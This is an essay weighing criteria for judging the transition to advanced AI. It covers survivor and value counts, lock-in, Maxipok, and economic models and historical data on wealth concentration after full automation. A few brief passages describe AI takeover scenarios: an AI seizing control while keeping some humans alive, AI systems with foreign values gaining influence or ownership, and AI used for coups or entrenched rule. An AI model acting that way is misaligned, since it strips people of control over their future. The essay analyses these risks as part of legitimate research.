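# Judging the transition to advanced AI by who keeps wealth, who survives and whose values last

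## The question and the ideas it rests on

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work that humans now do, including research and management. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to judge whether it goes well. Some look at how many of the people alive today survive it. Others look at who owns the machines afterwards, or at how many different outlooks on life still have resources behind them. Those who focus on ownership do so because they think the distribution of wealth and power when AI replaces human labour could shape the future for a very long time, in a way that earlier distributions did not.

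Two hypothetical outcomes show why the choice of measure matters. In Few Owners, all eight billion people alive today survive the transition, and a group of a thousand people ends up owning nearly all the machines, land and firms. The group pays everyone else an allowance that makes them richer than they are now. In Many Dead, a war over AI systems kills three billion people, and the five billion survivors own the machines in roughly equal shares.

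Over the next fifty years Few Owners looks far better, because it avoids three billion deaths, which far outweigh the loss of equality. The comparison is harder over longer periods. It depends on whether the thousand owners and their heirs keep their share for a million years or lose it within a century, what they want to do with it, whether the allowance depends on their goodwill, and whether broad ownership would stay broad. Economics, history and computer science offer some evidence on these points. How much the lives of people not yet born should weigh against the lives of people alive today is an ethical question that evidence alone does not answer.

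### Ownership, political power and values

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as who holds power or which values guide it, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. The term suggests that nobody can get out, but *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition, argues that this excludes some central cases. A ruler who could change course at any time but never does shapes the future just as firmly as one who can't. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature locks in at some date if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Lock-in is then a matter of degree, because there is no exact threshold for how far the uncertainty has to fall.

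*What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions for the group Formation Research, defines lock-in simply as a feature of the world staying stable for a long time. Because that definition also covers things like the Great Wall of China, the survey adds a list of the features worth worrying about, with separate entries for values and power structures. Ownership deserves its own entry too, because values, power structures and ownership often go together, but each can last without the others.

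Ownership lasts when the same people, or their heirs, keep the same shares of the world's assets. Space settlement is an extreme example. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds it at the start could hold it indefinitely, according to the post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...?* Even then, the owners' descendants might convert to another religion and spend the same wealth on it, or live under a government in which they have no say.

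Political power, the ability to make and enforce decisions that bind other people, can stay in the same hands while wealth spreads. An interview with the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, includes a scenario in which a handful of people come to decide American foreign policy and investment, and the public goes along with it because it is getting rich. Such rulers could also come to want different things, and their power would then outlast their original values.

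Values can outlast both the people who hold them and those people's fortunes. Forethought describes a constitution enforced by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can do. The founders train the system to uphold the text, give it authority over police and military machines, and store copies of it in several places. Someone periodically reloads the original system to check that its successors still follow the text. Even if the founders died and strangers inherited their fortunes, the same constitution would remain in force. The essay treats the persistence of values as much more important than that of any individual or regime.

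### Counting survivors and counting values

The survivor count is the expected number of people alive today who live through the transition. It is the sum of each possible number of survivors multiplied by its probability. A plan with a 90 per cent chance that all eight billion survive and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does has a survivor count of 7.2 billion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a closely related measure, the expected years of life remaining to existing people.

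The value count is the number of distinct outlooks that still direct some resources after the transition. It differs from the number of powerholders, who are the people or groups with a lasting say over how resources are used. A thousand powerholders who come from one company and share its culture may have only a few outlooks between them. The value count in Few Owners could therefore be anywhere from one to about a thousand, with a survivor count of eight billion. Many Dead has a lower survivor count, five billion, but very likely a much higher value count.

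Someone can care about either count for its own sake, as an intrinsic criterion, or use it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a good long-run future. A person values a count intrinsically if they would still mind a change in it when the long-run future stayed the same. For example, they might think a billion extra deaths terrible even if the year 3000 looks the same either way. Someone who wants many survivors because a society that protects its people probably also protects its institutions is using the survivor count as a proxy, and should drop it on learning that protecting people and protecting institutions don't go together.

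The value count can also matter intrinsically or as a means. Fairness is a reason to care about it intrinsically, or at least to care about the spread of power behind it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* accepts that extreme concentration of power is unfair, but sets the point aside to model how diversity among powerholders affects the chance of a near-best future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also gives diversity a role as a means. He defines viatopia as a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be, and thinks it plausible that many moral points of view can flourish there.

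One reason diversity might help is that it allows moral trade, an exchange between parties with different values that leaves the world better by each party's standards. For example, if one group cares mostly about wilderness on Earth and another about building cities in distant space, each can give up its claim to the region that matters less to it, and both gain. A lone powerholder has nobody to trade with. But having more outlooks also makes it more likely that there will be conflict and that somebody will want to destroy what the others value, so a larger number of outlooks is a better sign only under some conditions.

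Proxies attract people partly because of cluelessness, which means having no good grounds for saying which of two acts has the better long-run effects. We can estimate how many people a plan would kill, but we can't calculate how good the world will be in a million years. But a person who is clueless about the far future has no grounds for trusting the proxy either, because trusting it means believing that plans that kill fewer people tend to lead to better far futures. An intrinsic criterion avoids this problem, but its defender has to show that the number of deaths matters enough to outweigh whatever else might be at stake.

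### The total view and the person-affecting view

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. This view offers one explanation of why human extinction would be worse than the deaths it involved. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, but other people will survive them. On the total view, those survivors matter because of the vast number of flourishing lives that could follow. This explanation assumes that future lives will be good on balance, which philosophers dispute. Some people who dread extinction instead want to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value, without adding up future well-being.

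On the person-affecting view, actions matter because of how they affect particular people, usually those who already exist. Someone who is never born is not there to miss a happy life, so the loss of billions of future people does not count as a harm to them. Bostrom contrasts this perspective, in which each individual's risk of dying is prominent, with an impersonal one, in which risks to humanity's whole future become a central concern. The survivor count fits the person-affecting view well, but it omits how long and how well people live after the transition, which existing people also care about.

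The two views lead to different choices in a case like this one. Under a cautious plan, 1.2 billion of today's eight billion people are certain to die, and civilisation then recovers in full. Under a gamble, there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of survivors is 6.8 billion under the cautious plan and 7.2 billion under the gamble, so a person who counts only existing lives takes the gamble. If humanity's survival would lead to a trillion good future lives, the gamble reduces the expected number of those lives by a hundred billion, so anyone who holds the total view chooses the cautious plan.

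### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been. The second half covers worlds in which people survive, possibly in large numbers. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

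Forethought also denies that extinction is always an existential catastrophe, and a case from Mogensen helps explain why someone might agree. He imagines a future with no human organisms, in which billions of minds originally scanned from human brains live on computers and have a psychology much like ours. Whether humanity has survived depends on why one cared about its survival. Someone who wanted to conserve something like present humans may see a loss if our descendants become radically alien, but someone who cared about the values that govern the future may not, provided the changes came about for the right reasons.

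Avoiding existential catastrophe still leaves open how good the future is. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which tells people acting for the impartial good to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Forethought tests the rule on an imaginary strong world government. The government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. The gain in expected value from an action x over a baseline b is

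(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if the world avoids it. Set the value of the future without the government at 100. Better odds of survival then add 0.01 × 100 = 1, while the poorer future subtracts 1 × 5 = 5. Maxipok recommends the government anyway. The 5 per cent is a stipulation, so the case says nothing about real governments, but it shows how a criterion that looks only at survival can pick the worse option when the quality of the future can also lock in.

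### The chain of claims

The claim that today's distribution could matter for the very long run has several steps, which follow a forecast by Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, who disclaims any view about what ought to happen:

1. Automation makes capital the main source of income.
2. Shares of wealth then stop changing.
3. Wealth carries control over what happens in the world.
4. Control carries values, because those in control can keep the world serving what they care about.
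5. So the distribution at the start matters for a very long time.

The argument depends on every step being true. Someone who gives each of the first four steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24 per cent chance. Concentrated power could still be harmful if one of the steps is false, because a small group could use AI to stage a coup and entrench its rule without ever having been rich.

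**From automation to capital income.** The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of machines, land, firms and other assets rather than to workers as wages. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when adding capital raises capital's share, which happens when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. In the textbook model where σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. Quadrupling the capital per worker therefore doubles the ratio if σ is 2 and cuts it to a quarter if σ is 0.5.

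Full automation means that machines can replace human labour in every task that matters to production. In the model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), if some essential tasks still need human thought, AI's share of income rises for a while and then declines towards its earlier level. If human thought stops being essential in the model, wages shrink towards zero relative to income from capital. The relevant evidence is therefore economic: estimates of σ, growth models, and records of which tasks still need people.

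**From capital income to fixed shares.** High capital income does not by itself fix anyone's share of wealth. If every owner saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return, the ratios between their fortunes stay constant, but even small differences in growth change them. Over a century, a fortune that grows at 5 per cent a year becomes 2.6 times larger relative to one that grows at 4 per cent. Models of saving and investment and historical records of how long families have kept their wealth are both relevant to whether shares stay fixed.

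**From wealth to control.** *How to make the future better* gives a reason to expect a tighter connection between wealth and control than today's. Once human labour has lost its economic value, whoever can spend the most on computing power to run AI systems has access to greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. But owners control an asset only while somebody enforces their title to it. A state can tax or seize property, and even in *Redistributive Policies*, human ownership of capital depends on whether AI systems respect human property rights. The scenario from the Hadshar interview also counts against a tight connection, because the public grows richer while losing influence. The evidence on this question comes from law, political history and policy analysis.

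Past rulers depended on supporters whose loyalty could waver and on successors they could not fully shape. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rulers could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. It is a technical question whether engineers could build such systems and keep their goals stable when the systems are copied, learn new things or come under attack.

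Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets three conditions for an effect to count: it could easily not have happened, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes the expected value of the future. The last condition fails if powerholders with very different starting values would all end up doing much the same good things. One argument for such convergence is that people's wants for themselves become satisfied as they get richer, while their wish to do good may not, so very rich people with even a weak moral motive might devote almost everything to moral ends.

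Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that some selfish wants have no limit, and that moral ends can be mistaken. Its example is a believer who uses vast resources to build endless temples to a favoured god. A dictator could also learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. These replies make full convergence doubtful, but they do not show how far apart the resulting futures would be, or which starting distribution would lead to the better one. Progress on those questions depends on ethical argument and on models of how people's values change when they reflect, and the inputs to such models are still mostly guesses.

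## Economic models of wealth shares after full automation

Christiano's forecast begins with a model that he calls naive and contrary to the evidence. In this model, people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls the old resources controls the new ones. If everyone reinvested everything, total resources would grow but each person's share would stay the same. If some people spent part of what they had, their share would shrink until very patient investors held nearly everything, and the distribution would hardly change after that. Someone who acquired 1 per cent of the world's resources could expect to keep that share for a very long time.

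"Whoever" here refers to values more than to people. Christiano treats a person as a mixture of motives, and a motive controls a resource when somebody uses the resource to serve that motive. The economic models below track owners, so they are relevant to Christiano's claim only to the extent that owners and their heirs keep the same motives.

History has not followed the naive model. Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, and that patient investors have not taken over the economy. He attributes this to people having been the most important resource, since nobody, however rich, really controls the next generation. A factory owner can leave the factory to her daughter, but she has no control over the engineers who will one day design a better factory for a competitor.

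Machine intelligence could remove this exception. Once cheap machines push wages below what a person needs to live on, nearly all value lies in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, and people can own these assets and their output. Christiano finds it plausible, though very far from certain, that the distribution of influence would then become fixed. He offers this as a forecast, not a recommendation, and adds that influence might shift a great deal during the transition, perhaps towards machines whose values are foreign to ours.

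### When capital takes nearly all income

The forecast needs capital income to dominate wages. The textbook model with a constant elasticity of substitution σ describes production with the function

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, and K and L are again capital and labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity σ equals 1/(1−ρ), where ρ is at most 1, so capital and labour are gross substitutes when ρ is positive.

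If markets are competitive, a unit of capital earns its marginal product, which is the extra output that one more unit would add. For this function the marginal product is aK^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying it by K gives total capital income, and dividing that by Y gives the capital share. With k standing for capital per worker, K/L, the result simplifies to

capital share = ak^ρ / (ak^ρ + 1 − a)

As capital per worker grows, the share tends to 1 if σ is above 1, because ρ is then positive and k^ρ grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so k^ρ and the share both shrink towards zero. If σ is 1, the share stays at a.

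Suppose capital starts with a third of all income (a = 1/3 and k = 1) and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. Capital's share rises to 83 per cent if σ is 2, but falls to half of one per cent if σ is 0.5. Workers can gain in absolute terms even when their share falls sharply. If σ is 2, output per worker rises sixteenfold while labour's share falls from 67 to 17 per cent, so the average wage quadruples.

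### Why the future might differ from the past

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless strong redistribution or a shock such as a large war interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published in December 2025, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

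They argue that σ has been below 1 in the past, which makes accumulation by the rich self-defeating. A third hammer adds little to a workshop whose one worker has two hands. As owners add machines, the return on each machine falls faster than the number of machines rises, and wages go up because workers are scarce. In the example with σ at 0.5, owners who increase their capital a hundredfold earn about 98 per cent less from it in total than they did before.

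Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, dated 1961 to 2017, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Other evidence supports this. Among countries with the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas each technological advance could have permanently raised the growth rate if capital could already expand output without more workers.

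Piketty's main evidence against σ being below 1 is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century, and capital's share of income dipped. If σ were below 1, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who finds that the amount of capital and its share moved in opposite directions after excluding housing and properly accounting for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods.

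All these estimates come from economies in which machines could not do most of what people do. They are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but we can't infer from them what σ will be once machines can do those things. Trammell and Patel base their argument about the future on the definition of full automation. Their definition, set out in a January 2026 note, requires that machines can make a close substitute for a good or service and that capital is abundant. People may still work in such a world, and wages may be very high.

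Some jobs, such as those of athletes and actors, may always belong to humans. If audiences accept machine-made entertainment as a close substitute, human performers won't be a bottleneck, and capital's share of income can still approach 1. If audiences insist on humans, they will spend a growing part of their budgets on them as everything else gets cheap, and labour's share could even rise. The forecast of a capital share near 1 therefore depends on consumers' tastes as well as on technology.

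### How one owner's share changes

Trammell and Patel list four conditions under which income inequality would stop growing after full automation. Everyone would have to face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return. Inequality would then stay at the level set by the initial ownership of productive capital.

They suggest that inequality would stay very high, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The highest figure that they know of for any country's income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They start from the Gini for wealth in the United States, which is about 0.75, and guess a higher figure because poorer households mostly own modest houses, which are of little use for making robots or computers. Company shares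 are more useful in an automated economy, and richer people own most of them.

Simple algebra shows what happens when saving or returns differ. Let owner i have wealth W_i, out of a total W, so that the owner's share is x_i = W_i/W. If all income comes from capital, and the owner earns a return r_i and saves a fraction s_i of it, then the fortune grows at the rate g_i = s_i × r_i. Total wealth grows at ḡ, the average of everyone's growth rates weighted by their wealth. A ratio grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, so

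growth rate of x_i = g_i − ḡ

An owner who starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and whose wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, has about 2.7 per cent after 100 years and 60 per cent after 500. The share can't pass 100 per cent, because ḡ, the growth rate of total wealth, rises towards the growth rate of the owner's wealth as the share increases.

High returns make wealth concentrate faster among those who save more. If two people both earn a 5 per cent return, the wealth of the one who saves 90 per cent of their income grows half a percentage point a year faster than that of the one who saves 80 per cent. If both earn 50 per cent, the gap is five points. An owner who starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and keeps a five-point advantage over everyone else would hold half of it after about 92 years. Modest differences in willingness to save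 could therefore matter much more in a fast-growing automated economy than they do now.

Wages currently have the opposite effect. A person with savings of 10,000 dollars who adds 2,000 dollars from wages in a year increases their wealth by 20 per cent before interest, while no salary makes much difference to a billionaire's growth rate. People with little wealth can therefore catch up by working, much as young people do when they save for retirement. If wages become negligible next to capital income, this catching up stops. Someone who spends half of their fortune halves their share of wealth, and would need about 70 years to recover it even if their wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than total wealth.

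Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones over the past 75 years or so because imported machines and methods could make their many workers more productive. Without that advantage, relative incomes per person would roughly follow each country's initial capital per person. Natural resources would help some countries, but they currently account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

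### Unequal returns and risk

Large investors may keep earning higher returns than small ones. Many investments have fixed costs, such as examining a company, that only a large stake can justify. Some of the fastest growth happens while companies are still private, when most people can't buy their shares. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. They attribute the rise to intangible assets, such as unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to value and that lose value when the firm discloses them.

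This trend could reinforce itself. Companies accept the cost of a stock-market listing to gain access to the general public's savings, so they would have less reason to list if a few people owned nearly everything. But AI could also make it cheaper to value private companies and to pool small savings into large funds. Trammell and Patel think the gap in returns is unlikely to vanish entirely, but they do not estimate its size. In the share rule, that size determines whether one owner pulls away over decades or over millennia.

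Today, founders also change the ranking of fortunes. An entrepreneur with an idea and no money can end up richer than the investors who backed her. Trammell and Patel argue that if AI systems found the companies instead, the entrepreneur will be an asset that people own and leave to their children.

Attitudes to risk also affect wealth shares. An investment with an even chance each year of gaining 50 per cent or losing 40 per cent gains 5 per cent a year on average. But someone who puts all their wealth into it every year will almost certainly end up with next to nothing, because one good year and one bad year together turn 100 dollars into 90. Someone who invests a quarter of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash will typically see their wealth grow by about 0.6 per cent a year. A quarter is the share given by the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of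 wealth.

If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and some people invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion, the probability that those people own almost everything tends to 1 over time. Trammell and Patel conclude that the future would belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest in a Kelly-like way and find ways to bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. The result holds in the limit of infinite time, so it does not show how long the process takes.

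Such a process would also select for values that favour waiting, because the people and institutions that hold them would still have resources at the end. A philanthropist who gives her fortune away this century loses her share, however good the causes, while a foundation that spends as slowly as the law allows keeps growing.

### Models in which fortunes keep breaking up

Other economists have built models in which wealth is very unequal but the inequality stabilizes. In *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021), households differ in skill and accumulate wealth until a random shock wipes out their assets and leaves them with only their wages. Together, accumulation and these shocks produce a stable distribution. Among households with the same wages, total wealth, including the value of future wages, follows a Pareto distribution, a standard description of very unequal quantities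 in which a single number measures how much the people at the top have.

In the basic version of the model, that number equals the capital share after depreciation, α. For a Pareto distribution, the richest 1 per cent then hold a share of wealth equal to 0.01^(1−α), which is 2.5 per cent when α is 0.2, 25 per cent when α is 0.7 and 79 per cent when α is 0.95. Moll and colleagues note that the basic version gives a value of about 0.2, while the data on wealth suggest about 0.7, and they add risky returns to the model to close the gap. They designed the model to study the automation of routine jobs since 1980. If the formula held up to full automation, inequality would still be stable, but the richest would hold nearly all the wealth.

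Lock-in depends more on whether the same people stay rich than on whether inequality is stable, and in this model the people at the top keep changing. If a fortune has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each year, it has about a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. The owner in the earlier example, whose fortune grows one percentage point faster than everyone else's until it reaches 60 per cent of the world's wealth, would have only that chance of keeping it that long. The top 1 per cent could hold 79 per cent of all wealth in every century while hardly any family stayed in that group.

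In the preprint *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) gets a similar result from a simulation. Households earn different returns, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and a household that does well one year tends to do well the next. Some households die each period, and poor newcomers replace them. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1 per cent hold about 24 per cent of all wealth.

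Wealth shares stabilise in the simulation partly because households' advantages in returns fade. Wossnig lets 92 per cent of an advantage carry over from one year to the next, so half of it is gone after about eight years. A five-percentage-point advantage today can be expected to make a household a little less than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been, however long it waits. A permanent one-point advantage would multiply its relative wealth by nearly 150 over 500 years. Whether future returns behave more like Wossnig's or Trammell and Patel's depends on how much of the difference between households comes from luck and individual skill, which fade, and how much comes from being rich, which gives an advantage for as long as the fortune lasts.

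Both of these stable models also rely on wages. In the model of Moll and colleagues, a household that loses everything starts again from its wages. In Wossnig's simulation, wealth doesn't concentrate without limit because workers buy shares out of their savings. Full automation would weaken or remove both mechanisms, so these models don't show that wealth would stop concentrating once wages are negligible. In both models, inequality depends heavily on how often large fortunes fail.

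### Saving before the transition

If wealth shares settle when AI replaces human labour, people have a reason to build up wealth beforehand. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this incentive. In the model, AI workers replace all human workers at an uncertain date. The total number of workers stays the same, but households own the AI workers, and richer households get more of them. A household whose wealth is z times the average receives AI labour in proportion to z^λ, where λ measures how strongly wealth affects the allocation.

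If λ is 0, everyone gets the same amount of AI labour, as if the government gave each person a machine that earned exactly their old wage. If λ is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice the AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much. Each household keeps its allotment permanently, so relative wealth on a single date determines all later income from AI labour.

Maresca takes the probable dates of AI's arrival from two sets of forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, and assumes that productivity growth then jumps from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year. The table shows the resulting interest rates in the model's first year.

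| Forecast | λ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Interest rates rise because owning capital brings a claim on future AI labour as well as the usual return. Lenders give up that claim and want compensation for it. Most of the effect appears as soon as wealth has any influence on who gets AI labour, and raising λ from 1 to 4 adds little.

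When λ is 1, households in the model start out saving around 80 per cent of output. They all begin with the same wealth and make the same choices, so their shares stay equal and nobody gains from the saving. Everyone would be better off if they agreed to save less, but each household has a reason to break the agreement. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real people to respond less strongly.

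Because the households are identical, the model can't show how a race would change an unequal distribution of wealth, but its rule for allotting AI labour gives a hint. When λ is 1, households get AI labour in proportion to their existing wealth. When λ is 2 and one of two households has twice the wealth of the other, the richer one has two thirds of the wealth but gets four fifths of the AI labour. Maresca thinks λ may well be above 1, but he has no data on its value and leaves open whether markets or politics would allot the labour.

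The fixed supply of AI labour also matters. If firms can produce more AI workers whenever it is profitable, competition pushes down the income from each one, and a household that missed the allotment can buy some later. Maresca mentions a model with a growing stock of AI labour as a possible extension. The race would probably be less intense in that model, although people who started with more capital could still buy more AI workers.

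### Albrecht's objections

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make workers easier to replace and raise the capital share a good deal, but he objects to the further claim that labour's share falls to nearly zero. If the capital share rose to 70 or 80 per cent and stopped there, it would transform the economy, but people would still earn substantial wages.

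When σ is above 1, the capital share tends to 1 if capital per worker grows for ever. Albrecht argues that this growth could stop. Investors add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover depreciation, the value it loses each year, plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the return falls to the sum of the two, investors stop adding capital and the capital share stops rising.

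In the earlier example, with a at 1/3, σ at 2 and capital initially equal to one year's output, the return on an extra machine falls as capital accumulates but never goes below a^(1/ρ), or about 11 per cent a year. If depreciation is 5 per cent and savers want 3 per cent, the return always exceeds the required 8 per cent, so capital grows without limit and its share tends to 1. If depreciation is 10 per cent instead, the required return is 13 per cent, and investors stop adding capital when capital per worker is about 138 times its original level and capital's share is 85 per cent.

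Albrecht thinks AI will raise depreciation because fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete. He considers depreciation of 30 per cent a year plausible for advanced AI hardware, which would put the hurdle at about 33 per cent. Piketty's critics raised an older version of this problem. Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy* reports the economist Lawrence Summers's point that the extra output from each added unit of capital may decline slowly as capital grows, but total depreciation rises in proportion to the capital stock, and the return that matters is the one left after depreciation.

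Trammell and Patel accept in a footnote that the return on capital after depreciation can stay above zero only if capital can grow exponentially on its own. They also cite a finding that graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, lose about 30 per cent of their value a year. They still expect returns many times higher than 5 per cent after full automation, because factories that can build more factories without workers could multiply quickly. This is a reason to expect high returns at first, but it does not show that returns would stay above the hurdle no matter how much capital people built.

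But Albrecht's figure probably overstates the obstacle. When a new chip does twice the work of last year's at the same price, the old one loses about half its value, but savers also get twice as much computing for their money. Albrecht's model includes the loss but not the gain, because it assumes that a unit of saving can never buy more than one unit of effective capital. Physical wear brings no such gain, but Albrecht suggests it might be only about 5 per cent a year.

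Albrecht also considers whether labour could become worthless without endless accumulation, and concludes that machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people. Even that would not be enough in the production function above. With perfect substitution (ρ = 1), the function becomes Y = aK + (1−a)L. An extra worker then always adds 1−a, so labour's share falls to zero only if capital keeps growing. Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation, which they added the day after his article came out, requires capital to be abundant but does not require labour to be worthless. Albrecht disputes whether capital would become abundant enough.

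Albrecht barely addresses how concentrated ownership of capital could become. He measures inequality by the division of income between workers and owners of capital, which he admits is a big assumption, and he mentions that investors may earn different returns without working out the consequences. Ownership could become very concentrated even if the capital share stopped at 80 per cent. Suppose everyone earns the same return but some people are more patient than others. Investors add capital until the return falls to the lowest level the most patient people will accept, and at that return everyone else prefers to spend. The most patient people gradually acquire nearly all the capital, while the rest live on wages. Albrecht's objection therefore gives a reason to expect that most people would keep an income, but much less reason to expect that they would keep a share of ownership.

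### What the models take for granted

Most of these models assume that firms compete. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares a competitive AI industry with a monopoly and finds that a monopolist restricts the use of AI, which slows the transition. A monopolist can also charge more than its machines cost to run, and its shareholders receive that profit on top of the ordinary return on capital. Wealth could therefore become concentrated before capital has replaced much labour. Trammell and Patel's prediction about which owners win also assumes that everyone with the same budget can eventually buy equally good investment advice, but a dominant AI company might prefer not to sell it.

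The models also assume that the owners are people. One reader, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, objects that AI systems would more likely end up owning the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AI systems would be better than human investors at choosing which to buy. If AI systems could own property themselves, the human share of wealth could shrink towards zero even if the law perfectly protected people's property.

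Physical limits are another difficulty. If productivity grew by 30 per cent a year, as Maresca assumes, it would be about 10^57 times higher after 500 years. Shortages of land, energy and raw materials would surely slow growth long before then. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources eventually to earn close to 100 per cent of income, compared with about 5 per cent now. The largest owners could then be those who had claimed or bought land and energy early, even if others had been better at building machines. Returns would presumably be lower too, so differences in saving would change wealth shares more slowly.

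Finally, the long-run results hold only if saving habits last. Trammell and Patel expect owners to use trusts, and perhaps AI systems that reliably follow instructions, to stop their heirs from spending too much. Without these, the owner whose share of the world's wealth grows from 1 to 60 per cent in 500 years needs about twenty generations of descendants who all keep the fortune together and choose to grow it faster than everyone else.

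## Data on how long fortunes last and who owns AI now

Economists have rarely followed real families for twenty generations, but tax records from Florence span about nineteen. In 1427 the Florentine republic surveyed the occupations and assets of about 10,000 families. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared these families with people who had the same surnames and paid tax in the city in 2011.

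They had no family trees, so they used averages for each surname. They estimated what people with each surname earned and owned in 1427, allowing for age and sex, then checked whether the surnames that were richer then belong to richer taxpayers now. About 800 surnames appear in both records, and 52,000 modern taxpayers have one of them.

Barone and Mocetti's main result is an elasticity of about 0.04, which means that a 1 per cent difference in ancestors' earnings goes with a difference of about 0.04 per cent in their descendants' earnings. If people with one surname earned twice as much as people with another in 1427, their namesakes earn about 3 per cent more today. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile of the 1427 distribution earn about 5 per cent more than descendants of one at the 10th percentile, and have about 12 per cent more real wealth. Barone and Mocetti estimate modern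 wealth using income from real estate, so they can't see who inherited company shares.

These effects are small. The elasticity for wealth is between 0.02 and 0.03, so one surname's holders would have to have been about 40 to 300 times as rich as another's in 1427 for people with that surname to be 12 per cent richer now. The standardised coefficient of 0.09 suggests that ancestors' wealth accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in wealth between surnames. But the link is unlikely to be a coincidence. Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

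The link is also much stronger than short-run estimates predict. The elasticity between parents and children in Florence today is about 0.5. If every generation had passed on half of its advantage, about two millionths of it would be left after nineteen generations. Barone and Mocetti work out what could explain the difference:

- If children inherit advantages only from their parents, the elasticity between parents and children must have been above 0.9 until the nineteenth century. An advantage that shrinks by a tenth each generation takes about 200 years to halve.
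- If grandparents also have a direct effect, a third as large as that of parents, an elasticity slightly above 0.6 is enough.
- Families may pass on some underlying advantage that their earnings reflect only imperfectly. In that case, each generation would have to pass on 80 to 90 per cent of it.

The data can't separate these explanations. But surnames accounted for more of the differences in income in the fifteenth century than in 2005, which suggests that mobility used to be lower.

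More than half of the 1427 surnames have no match in 2011. Some families died out or moved away, and privacy rules hide surnames that five or fewer taxpayers share. If the missing families kept no trace of their ancestors' position, the elasticity falls to 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth. Migration into the city could bias the result the other way, because later arrivals who happened to have an old Florentine surname make the link between real ancestors and descendants look weaker than it is.

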